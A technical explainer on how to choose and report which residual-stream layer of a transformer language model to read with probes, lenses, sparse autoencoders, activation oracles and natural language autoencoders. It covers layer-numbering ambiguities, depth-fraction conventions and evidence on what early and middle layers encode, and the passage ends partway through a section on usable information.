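# Choosing which residual-stream layer to read in a large language model

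## The residual stream and how its layers are counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, which passes every token through a stack of layers of the same design. The network keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and its value at a particular point an activation.

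People study activations to learn what a model represents, as opposed to what it writes. Several tools turn an activation into something a person can use, such as a yes-or-no label or a paragraph of description, and all of them need a vector from a particular layer. A model with 28 layers has 28 candidate vectors for each token, plus the vector it started from. The candidates differ because each includes one more layer's output than the last. Practitioners often start at a conventional fraction of the depth, such as the halfway point, but this requires an agreed way of counting layers, which the published literature lacks.

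### The path of one token

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an open model with 28 layers. Each token enters as a row number in a table called the embedding, and that row is the token's first vector, which is 3,584 numbers long. Next come the layers, which many authors call blocks. Each block has an attention step and a feed-forward step, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each step computes a vector of the same length and adds it to the stream. After the last block, the model rescales the stream (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores at a given position are the model's prediction of the next token.

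Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the work of one block as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here ℓ is the block number, which runs from 1 to L, the number of blocks in the model. The vector h with index ℓ−1 is the stream as it enters the block, and h₀ is the embedding. Attn is the output of the attention step. The primed h is the stream after attention's output has been added. The MLP takes this vector as input, so its output can depend on what attention has just added. The vector h with index ℓ is the stream as it leaves the block, which is what "the activation at layer ℓ" normally means.

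The equations omit normalisation. In models such as Llama and Qwen, the attention and MLP steps each work on a normalised copy of the stream. The stream itself passes from block to block unnormalised, and the model normalises it only after the last block.

Substituting each block's equation into the next gives a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k) \right)$$

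The activation at layer 20 is the embedding plus forty contributions, two from each of the first 20 blocks. Blocks only add to the stream and never overwrite it. Information can therefore survive through many layers, but a later block can remove it by adding its opposite.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the available positions, uses them to form a weighted sum of vectors derived from the stream at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP applies the same function to each position separately. The embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, so anything in the stream at that word that distinguishes the two must arrive through attention. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can't attend to later ones. In *Mechanistic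 Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) tested whether activations reveal how demanding an exam question is. They took their vectors at the final token of each prompt because it is the only position that has attended to the whole prompt.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli give a shorter update, in which the new stream is the old stream plus Attn(x) plus MLP(x), with both steps acting on the same x. They label this a simplification, and although a few architectures such as GPT-J do work that way, the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in their study do not. The difference matters when extracting activations because a two-step block has a third place to read besides its input and output, namely the vector between the attention and MLP steps.

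### Tools that read an activation

The simplest tool for reading a layer is a linear probe, which computes a score, w·x + b, from one activation x for one property that the researcher picked in advance. Training fits the weights w and the offset b to labelled examples and takes little data and compute. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on 450 prompts. Each layer needs its own probe, so probing every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for one property takes 28 small regressions.

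A lens converts an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens needs no training, since it skips the remaining blocks and multiplies the activation by the model's own unembedding. This assumes that vectors from the middle of the network have the same format as vectors from the end, but Barez and colleagues point out that the two may differ a great deal. The tuned lens applies a learned matrix and offset before the unembedding, with one pair per layer. Each pair is trained to bring the lens's prediction close to the model's actual output, which requires text but no labels. Instead of learning a matrix, the Jacobian lens computes one by averaging the derivative of the final-layer stream with respect to the stream at layer ℓ over many prompts and positions.

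A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. From the activation r it computes a list of strengths, a = σ(W_enc r + b_enc), which is much longer than r but mostly zeros. It then rebuilds the activation as W_dec a + b_dec. The W's are learned matrices, the b's are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function. Someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. An SAE is trained on a large collection of activations, normally from the one layer it will be used on. Other groups have already published trained SAEs for popular open models. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs from three such suites, Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope.

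Other readers use a language model to do the decoding. Patchscopes, which needs no training, copies an activation into a placeholder position of a new prompt and lets the model continue the text. The model was not trained on such inputs, and the content can come out distorted. An activation oracle (AO) is a language model fine-tuned to take one or more activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, spent 10 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train an oracle for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 to train one for Llama-3.3-70B. Each oracle covers three depths (25%, 50% and 75%), so the compute per layer is lower still. The answers are hard to check, though. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a confound called text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding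 text from the activation and answer from that text alone. The answer then shows only what a person could have worked out by reading the prompt.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words without being given a question. It has two language models, a verbalizer that writes a description of the activation and a reconstructor that is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first train both models on machine-written summaries of text, then train them together, rewarding descriptions that let the reconstructor closely match the original activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares an NLA to an SAE, with ordinary English in place of the learned dictionary.

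Of these readers, the NLA takes the most compute to build for one layer. For Gemma-3-27B, the joint training took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each, or about 580 GPU-hours, not counting the preliminary training on summaries. An oracle for three depths of a model more than twice that size took less than a sixth as many GPU-hours, if the two types of chip are treated as equal. Running an NLA is also slow, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. The layer is hard to change once training has begun, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after the chosen layer, and changing the layer requires a new reconstructor. The baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, reads and reconstructs only layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. Someone training an NLA therefore usually has to choose a layer before seeing how well it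 works, whereas someone training probes can try every layer first.

### The fraction of variance explained

SAEs and NLAs both rebuild the activation, and this allows a score that needs no labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell \rVert^2}$$

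The hatted h is the reconstruction, the barred h is the mean activation at that layer, and 𝔼 is the average over a collection of activations. The numerator is the reader's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error from always returning the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, always returning the mean scores 0, and a reader that does worse than the mean scores below 0. Some papers report the fraction itself as unexplained variance, in which case lower is better.

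In the Gemma run above, FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71, so the remaining error fell from 62% of the variance to 29%. That is a real gain, but an FVE should be reported with its layer, because the denominator is the variance of the activations at one layer of one model on one body of text. Equal scores at two layers can therefore leave errors of quite different size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length one, which makes their FVE a score for direction only. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that activation norms (the lengths of the vectors) vary considerably between models, token positions and fine-tuned versions of a model. An FVE on raw activations would count errors on long vectors more heavily, so the two kinds of score are not interchangeable.

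FVE also measures only how much of the vector is reconstructed. A description could score well and still miss the one fact an auditor cares about if that fact accounts for little of the variance.

### Which vector is "layer 20"?

A published layer number is ambiguous unless the paper states how it counts layers. Tsatsos counts from 0, so layer 5 in that paper is the stream after the sixth block. Raimondi and Gabbrielli call the output of the first block Layer 1, so their layer 5 is the stream after the fifth block. Both papers state their convention. When a paper doesn't, the reader has to look for clues in the code or the wording. For example, Karvonen and colleagues insert activations into their oracle "after the second transformer layer" and, a few lines later, place the same operation in layer 1. The two statements agree only if the first layer is layer 0.

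The layer-counting convention affects the oracle's input because the prompt includes the layer number as text ("Layer 18:", followed by the placeholders and the question). A user whose code counts layers from 1 would give the oracle a vector from one layer labelled with an adjacent layer's number.

A second ambiguity is whether "block 20" refers to the residual stream entering the block or leaving it. The input of block 20 is the same vector as the output of block 19. Two people who number the blocks the same way can therefore both write "block 20" and mean vectors one block apart, because one records inputs and the other records outputs.

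Software can shift the numbering further. Many researchers run open models with Hugging Face's transformers library, which can return a list called hidden_states. For a model with L blocks, the list has L+1 entries because entry 0 is the embedding. Entry 20 is therefore the stream after twenty blocks, which is layer 19 in a paper that counts blocks from 0. "Layer 0" can mean either the embedding or the output of the first block, depending on the author.

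The last entry in the list poses a different problem. Tsatsos checked the library's code for Qwen2 and Llama models (version 5.19.0) and found that entries 1 to L−1 are the raw stream, while entry L has already passed through the final normalisation. This RMS normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The last entry therefore differs from the one before it by both the last block's contributions and this rescaling. A plot of vector length against depth will show a jump or drop at the end that no block produced, and a logit lens that normalises every entry before the unembedding will normalise the last one twice.

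The problem is less serious for probes. Tsatsos standardises each coordinate separately at each layer, which undoes the learned weights but not the division by each vector's own size. Very little of that study was affected, because the selection procedure picked the last layer, number 27, in only one of eight rounds of testing on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and every other layer in the paper is raw. The problem matters more for a study that draws conclusions about the final layer itself, such as how much information the stream still holds just before the output. Researchers can avoid it by attaching a small function to the last block to record its output directly, instead of using the library's final entry.

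The table sets out how the same vectors of a 28-block model appear under each way of counting.

| Vector | Blocks completed | Layer, counting from 0 | Layer, counting from 1 | Entry in hidden_states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| Output of the first block | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of the twentieth block | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Output of the twenty-first block | 21 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
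| Output of the last block, raw | 28 | 27 | 28 | absent |
| Output of the last block, normalised | 28 | no separate number | no separate number | 28 |

Giving the layer as a percentage of depth does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose activations are read from the output of block 20 in a 28-block model, with blocks counted from 0. Dividing the index by the number of blocks gives 20/28, or 71%, but 21 blocks have run by that point, and 21/28 is 75%. Wang and colleagues divide the index by the total, while other authors may divide the number of completed blocks without saying so. The two methods always differ by one block, which is 3.6 percentage points here and 1.25 in an 80-block model. Converting a percentage back to a layer can also require rounding. For example, a quarter of the way through the 34 blocks of Gemma-3-4B is block 8.5.

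Whether an error of one layer matters depends on what is being measured. Raimondi and Gabbrielli found that their probes' accuracy stayed stable across later layers once it had risen, so an error of one layer there would probably go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues removed from the stream the SAE features that a model's direct answer shared with its reasoned answer, and recorded how far the probability of the answer fell. In Llama-3.1-8B, that fall differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so someone who repeated the measurement one layer off could get a very different result and blame the method.

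A report of a residual-stream reading should name the exact model, the block index and the counting convention. It should also give the point within the block (input, halfway or output), the token position, and any normalisation applied by the library or the researcher. For example, Tsatsos fixes layer 18 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, counting from 0, which is the raw residual stream after the nineteenth of 28 blocks. The vectors are averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and each coordinate is standardised on the training prompts. If the vectors come from a library's list, the report should also give the library's version, since a later release could change what the last entry contains.

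## Starting from a fixed fraction of the network's depth

Researchers often describe the layer they read as a fraction of the model's depth, because the same layer number falls at different relative depths in different models. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 blocks and Qwen2.5-3B has 36, so layer 20 is close to the output in the first and just past the middle in the second. A fraction corrects for this difference in length, but it carries over from one model to another only if layers at the same relative depth have similar functions in both.

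### Conventions in use

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on activations from two-thirds of the way through three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). *NLA Models*, kitft's collection on Hugging Face, has four NLAs for open models, with the layer in each file name, such as L20 for Qwen2.5-7B. Single-layer SAEs are often described as coming from slightly deeper. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, which they describe as roughly three-quarters of the depth.

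For each layer, the table gives the published layer number divided by the number of blocks, and the share of blocks that have run if the numbering starts at 0. The oracles' layer numbers follow from their stated percentages. Two rows come from NLAs that other people trained: the baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* and AlexWortega's small replication in *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*.

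| Reader | Model | Blocks | Layer | Layer ÷ blocks | Share of blocks run, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9, 18, 27 | 25%, 50%, 75% | 28%, 53%, 78% |
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 20, 40, 60 | 25%, 50%, 75% | 26%, 51%, 76% |
| NLA (kitft) | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% | 75% |
| NLA (kitft) | Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 32 | 67% | 69% |
| NLA (kitft) | Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 41 | 66% | 68% |
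| NLA (kitft) | Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 53 | 66% | 68% |
| NLA (AlexWortega) | Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 18 | 64% | 68% |
| NLA (baseline) | Qwen3-8B | 36 | 24 | 67% | 69% |
| SAE (Zeng and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 11 | 69% | 75% |

The last column is probably the right one for kitft's models. kitft's model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, describes the vector as the output of block 20 but does not specify whether counting starts at 0 or 1. In AlexWortega's replication, which reuses parts of the released code unchanged, layer 18 is entry 19 of the hidden_states list, which is the output of the nineteenth block. If the original code counts the same way, the Qwen2.5-7B NLA reads the stream after 21 of 28 blocks.

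Zeng and colleagues' percentages also fit numbering the layers from 0. They describe layers 3 to 11 of a 16-block model as spanning a quarter to three-quarters of its depth, which is exact if layer 3 is the output of the fourth block and layer 11 is the output of the twelfth. Their "three-quarters" SAE and the "two-thirds" NLA for Qwen2.5-7B are therefore both at 75% depth.

The other NLAs in the table are close to two-thirds of the network's depth, but that same nominal fraction gave layer 20 in one 28-block model and layer 18 in another, a difference of seven percentage points. Anyone following a convention should take the layer from the model card and convert it, because "about two-thirds" is too imprecise to identify a layer.

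### The reasons people give

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their choice a middle-to-late layer but give no reason for two-thirds. The model card from kitft gives none either, and AlexWortega uses the same fraction without comment. Zeng and colleagues cite standard practice as their reason for using the three-quarters layer. In its summary of the oracle work, Anthropic says only that the activations come from multiple layers of the target model.

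The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* explains the choice of two-thirds depth by saying that the layer is deep enough for the stream to carry meaning but shallow enough that the stream has not collapsed toward the unembedding (come to hold little besides the next-token prediction). ToolHunter's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a directory entry that summarises the project's code repository, gives almost the same explanation in similar words. Both may have taken it from the repository's documentation, but neither credits a source, so for now the explanation can be attributed to the commentary but not to the people who trained the NLAs.

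*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) gives a fuller argument for a middle-to-late choice. Its detector judges whether a candidate answer to a multiple-choice question is correct, and two of the detector's three components read a fixed window of six layers. The paper argues that early layers group tokens by their surface form, late layers represent information in terms of the next output token, and the layers in between depend less on exact wording. This helps the detector work on questions phrased differently from its training data. The researchers fixed the window before seeing any results.

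They also trained an ordinary probe, using validation data to choose its layer. In a 32-block model, the chosen layer was between 13 and 16 for every training benchmark. The researchers take this as agreement with their argument, and it does support avoiding both ends of the network. But those layers are at 41% to 50% of the depth, well short of two-thirds, and the argument gives no reason to prefer 67% to 50%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not always use two-thirds themselves. For one audit, they trained an NLA just before the midpoint because an earlier study had located the feature they were looking for there.

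### The cost of trying other layers

A fixed fraction also saves compute, and for NLAs this may be the better justification. Joint training for one layer of Gemma-3-27B takes about 580 GPU-hours, so all 62 layers would take about 36,000. The true figure would differ somewhat because the reconstructor is smaller for early layers and larger for late ones, and preliminary training would add to it. Even comparing three layers would take around 1,700 GPU-hours, which most groups would rather use to train one NLA for longer.

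The same problem is milder for SAEs. Zeng and colleagues note that the compute and storage needed for a separate SAE at every layer grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The problem hardly arises for probes. One pass through the model records every layer's activations, so someone using probes has little reason to rely on a convention.

The compute argument also weakens as the target model shrinks. AlexWortega trained only small add-on weights (LoRA adapters) for Qwen3-1.7B, on a V100, a much older GPU than the H100. One joint training run took about five hours. Generating the descriptions in batches cut this to 33 minutes but slightly lowered the reconstruction score (an FVE of 0.362 against 0.382). Joint training for all 28 layers would therefore take about 140 hours, or about 15 with batching. The written summaries for the preliminary stage describe the text rather than any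 particular layer, so all 28 layers could use the same set. If the best depth carries over to larger models, tests on a small model could identify it before anyone trains on a large one.

Another option is to train one reader for many layers instead of a separate reader for each. The verbalizer in anicka's *NLA Activation Verbalizer* is a single adapter for all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and its prompt gives the depth of each activation as a percentage. Activation oracles do much the same for their three depths. Anyone using these readers still has to choose which layer to read.

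### Four stages of inference

The case for using a fixed fraction of depth rests on the idea that transformers go through the same phases in the same order, however many layers they have. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) presented the best-known version of this idea in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They damaged trained models one layer at a time and measured how well the models still predicted text.

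They either deleted a block or swapped two neighbouring blocks, without retraining the model. To delete block ℓ, they passed the stream from block ℓ−1 directly to block ℓ+1, giving the later block a kind of input that it never received in training. To swap two neighbours, they ran block ℓ+1 before block ℓ. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Both interventions did the most harm in the first and last layers and little harm in the middle. Swaps in the middle should have done far more damage if each block there depended on the finished output of the block just before it.

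Lad and colleagues used this pattern and further measurements to propose four stages. In detokenization, the earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units, so that the pieces of a name together represent one person. In feature engineering, the model builds features that represent properties of the entities and the task. In prediction ensembling, it turns those features into candidate next tokens. In residual sharpening, the last layers suppress features irrelevant to the final prediction.

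This picture makes the conventions look sensible. A layer a quarter of the way through the network would come after most of the detokenization, and one at two-thirds or three-quarters would have most of the features available before the last layers start removing them. Zeng and colleagues cite Lad and colleagues as their reason for having multi-layer SAEs cover the range from a quarter to three-quarters of the depth.

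The stages are a hypothesis about gradual changes, though, and researchers have since divided the network in other ways. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2025), for instance, describe three stages, in which the model mixes context, compresses it and then refines it for the task. The deletion experiments also measure effects on the output rather than what an activation contains. A model may predict the next word well without block 15 even if some property first becomes readable there. Wang and colleagues measured large differences between neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which is a reason not to treat the middle layers as uniform.

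### Comparing shallow and deep models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested the assumption behind fractions more directly in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They wanted to know whether a deeper model uses its extra layers for new kinds of computation or spreads the same computation over more steps. To find out, they trained linear maps from the residual stream of a shallower model to that of a deeper one. For layer i of the shallow model and layer j of the deep one, a map is a matrix W and an offset b chosen so that

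$$W\,h^{\text{shallow}}_i + b \approx h^{\text{deep}}_j$$

on the same text. The remaining error for each pair of layers shows how much of the deep model's activation can be predicted from the shallow model's.

The two explanations predict different patterns of error. If the deep model used its extra layers for new computation, its later activations should have no good counterpart in the shallow model, and the shallow model's last layers should best match layers near the middle of the deep model. If it spread the same computation over more layers, a layer halfway through one model should best match a layer halfway through the other. Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative depth mapped to each other best, as the second explanation predicts.

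This is the strongest support for using the same fractional depth in different models, but the best match among many layers may not be close. As with FVE, a good overall score can also hide a difference in a faint signal, such as whether the model suspects that it is being tested. This evidence is therefore more reliable for an NLA meant to reconstruct the whole vector than for a probe that detects one rare property.

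Csordás and colleagues also measured how much each layer changes the stream. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, write the relative contribution of a layer as

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_\ell - h_{\ell-1} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell-1} \rVert}$$

where the numerator is the length of what the layer adds and the denominator is the length of the stream it adds to. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half contribute much less than those in the first half, and that skipping them has a smaller effect on the predictions.

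Part of the fall in r may come from its denominator, the length of the residual stream vector. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* notes that this length grows with depth. If a layer adds a vector of length 10 to a stream of length 100, r is 0.10. If a later layer adds a vector of the same length to a stream of length 200, r is 0.05. The lower ratio still matters for reading the stream, because an addition of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. Activations from neighbouring layers should therefore be more alike in direction in the second half of the network than near the start, and being off by one layer should usually matter less at two-thirds of the depth than at one-tenth. This argument applies to the vector as a whole, however, and a small addition can still contain the one fact a probe is meant to detect.

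### Whether harder tasks use more depth

Using a fixed fraction also assumes that a model reaches the same stage of processing at the same depth on every prompt. If hard questions needed more layers, the right layer for an easy question would be too early for a hard one. Csordás and colleagues tested for this on mathematics problems of graded difficulty and on questions that require several facts in sequence, and found no evidence that models use later layers to combine intermediate results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) also found no systematic difference in relative depth across model sizes or levels of difficulty.

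Both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer. Curth and colleagues suspected that this could hide a real effect, so they designed a task with one-token answers. Each prompt is a short story about a family. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth; the last sentence stops just before the word for Elizabeth's relation to Michael. Difficulty is the number of relations the model has to combine, from two to ten, with 100 stories at each level. Only 14 answers are possible, such as "daughter" or "uncle". They applied the logit lens to every layer at the final token and recorded how much probability went to those 14 words.

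They ran this on 29 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. In every model, family words became highly probable from a layer around two-thirds of the way through. This independently supports the customary depth, using a tool that nobody had trained or tuned for it.

The exact depth was consistent within a family but differed between families. Phi-4 reached the point earliest and the Qwen2.5 models latest. Pythia's probabilities went up and down with depth instead of rising steadily. Qwen2.5-7B's NLA is also the deepest of kitft's four, although kitft doesn't say whether the two facts are connected.

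The logit lens complicates the comparison between families because it can only show an answer that is already in the unembedding's format. Curth and colleagues suggest that differences in training may cause models to reach this format at earlier or later layers. A Qwen2.5 model could therefore hold the answer well before the lens can show it. A trained probe doesn't need the answer to be in that format, so it might find much smaller differences between the families.

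The effect of story difficulty depended on model size. In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to emerge at the same layer for easy and hard stories, though these models were poor at the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories. One layer is about 3% of Llama-3.1-8B's depth, so a three-layer delay would move the best layer to read by nearly ten percentage points of depth.

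Curth and colleagues then traced when information moves between words. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and ran the model on the altered version. At one layer and one token, they replaced the activation with the one from the original story and checked whether the original answer returned. If restoring the changed word at layer 10 brings the answer back, some of the information required for the answer has not yet moved from that word to later tokens. If the answer doesn't return, the information has already moved to other tokens.

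In longer stories, the information moved on at earlier layers. Greater difficulty could therefore make the answer appear later at the end of the sentence, while the useful transfer at the relation word happened earlier. The evidence here is weaker, with about 30 stories for each setting. Longer stories also seemed to bring the information together earlier at the final token, but this did not recur with stories that had a wider mix of relations.

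This work qualifies the earlier negative findings without overturning them. It shows that some models use more depth for harder versions of one artificial task. It is unknown whether the same happens on ordinary questions in models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

### Carrying a fraction to another model

A fraction is safest between models of the same family that differ mainly in size. The linear maps of Csordás and colleagues and the family-by-family consistency that Curth and colleagues found both point that way. To convert a layer, one should use the number of blocks that have run:

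$$\ell' = \frac{(\ell + 1)\,L'}{L} - 1$$

Here ℓ is the layer in the first model, which has L blocks, and ℓ′ is the corresponding layer in the second, which has L′ blocks. Both count from 0. Layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B corresponds to layer 26 of the 36-block Qwen2.5-3B, since 21 of 28 blocks and 27 of 36 are both 75%. Using layer 20 in the 3B model would mean reading at 58% depth. When the result isn't a whole number, either neighbouring layer will do as a starting point.

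The same conversion is only a first guess between model families. Two-thirds of the depth may be some way past the point where an answer becomes readable through the unembedding in Phi-4, but short of that point in a Qwen2.5 model. The risk is greatest for the logit lens, which depends directly on the activations being in a format the unembedding can read. A reader trained on the new model's own activations can adapt to that model's format, though it can't recover information that has not yet reached the layer.

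Fine-tuning can change the depth at which a model's answers become readable. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories. When they adjusted only the attention steps, with LoRA adapters, the answers stayed readable at about the same depth as before. When they retrained every weight, the answers became readable much earlier, particularly in the larger models. The full retraining was extreme, since it rewarded only the answer token and destroyed the models' general ability to produce text. Ordinary fine-tuning is probably closer to the LoRA case, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

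Reading a single fixed layer can be misleading when comparing easy and hard prompts. Suppose a probe at 60% of the depth detects the correct answer on simple questions but misses it on difficult ones. The model may have failed to compute the difficult answers, or it may have computed them three layers later. Reading a few later layers as well would distinguish these explanations, and with probes this would take almost no extra compute.

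## Reading near the input: what the first layers do not yet hold

A probe can fail at a layer because the activation contains nothing about the property, or because it contains the property in a form that the probe can't decode. People often describe both cases by saying that the layer lacks the information, but switching to a different decoder can help only in the second.

A token's embedding in a Llama or Qwen model contains no information about the rest of the prompt. Chat prompts usually end with the same formatting tokens. When they do, the embedding at the final position is identical for every prompt, and a probe trained on it can do no better than chance. A score above chance points to a mistake, such as an off-by-one layer index. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the final position's embedding also encodes the prompt's length.

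### A toy case with two positions

Suppose a prompt has two tokens. The first is A or B with equal probability, and the second is always a question mark. The residual stream has two coordinates, and the embeddings are (1, 0) for A, (−1, 0) for B and (0, 1) for the question mark. The embedding at position 2 is (0, 1) whether the first token is A or B, so it contains no information about the first token.

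Now add one attention head. At position 2 it puts all its weight on position 1, copies the first coordinate and ignores the second. With the position in brackets above the layer number, the stream at position 2 becomes

$$h_1^{(2)} = (0, 1) + (\pm 1, 0) = (\pm 1, 1)$$

The sign of the first coordinate now identifies the first token. The head has increased the information about that token at position 2 from zero bits to one, while the two positions together still contain one bit.

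The general rule behind the second count is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and no computation on X alone can increase it. The streams at all positions after block ℓ, written H with index ℓ, are a function of the streams after block ℓ−1. For any property Y of the text,

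$$I(H_\ell; Y) \le I(H_{\ell-1}; Y)$$

The inequality does not apply in this way to a single position, where information can rise in an attention step.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rise of this kind in Llama 3.2-1B. The researchers took activations from 262,144 passages at token positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. For each layer and position, they trained an autoencoder with a binary code and measured the code's entropy, which is higher when the activations are more varied. At a given position, deeper layers had higher entropy. Entropy also grew with the number of preceding tokens until it levelled off, which happened later in deeper layers. The researchers infer that each layer has a fixed capacity and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. Their measurement can't distinguish discarding from distorting, which matters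 when choosing a reader.

### Injectivity

The head in the toy case copied its bit at full strength. If it instead put a thousandth of its weight on position 1 and the rest on position 2, the result would be (±0.001, 1). The whole bit would still be present, but a little noise would hide it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that real transformers almost never lose information about the prompt outright. By their theorem, the map from prompts to last-token activations is injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts always produce different activations.

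The theorem assumes a maximum prompt length, random initial weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes below 1. The model's components must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token activations is then a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has probability zero of choosing. It can't be zero everywhere if at least one choice of weights separates the prompts. If the prompts differ at an earlier token, a head that copies this token to the last position will separate them, much as in the toy case. The rest of the proof shows that training does not move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

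*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to individual layers. At each layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights, or almost no weights produce a collision. The embedding is in the first case, because prompts that end in the same token always share it. After the first block, the copying argument applies.

Models with rotary position encoding (RoPE) are an exception when the prompt is one token repeated, though few real prompts are. RoPE uses position only to compute the attention weights, and because every position in such a prompt has the same content, any weighted average of it is the same. The last activation is therefore the same for "the" as for five copies of "the", unless a special start token comes first.

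Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the last layer. Much of this growth may reflect longer vectors. Von Strauss found that, after correcting for length, separation stayed roughly constant across the layers of Llama-3 and Qwen models. Rounding the activations to 8 bits produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced some, mostly in deeper layers.

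Injectivity alone does not provide a way to recover the text, so Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, which tries candidate tokens at each position until the model reproduces the observed activation. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error. However, SIPIT needs the activations at every position, and most readers receive only one or a few. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from internal states, but also names the loss of features in deep layers as an obstacle its methods had to overcome.

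Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". With exact numbers, this holds for nearly all prompts from the first block onwards. So a claim that an activation has degraded should usually mean that its contents are harder to extract, not that the model has destroyed them. But this standard for the presence of information is very easy to meet. The embeddings of a mathematics problem, taken together, contain its answer, because the answer follows from the text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, under which a model counts as invertible if someone can find a function that inverts it.

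### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure of extractability. One first fixes a class of readers 𝒱, such as all linear probes. Each reader f takes an activation x and gives a probability for every possible value of the property Y. The remaining uncertainty is the average log loss of the best reader in the class:

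$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information is the improvement over the best guess that the same class can make without seeing the activation:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

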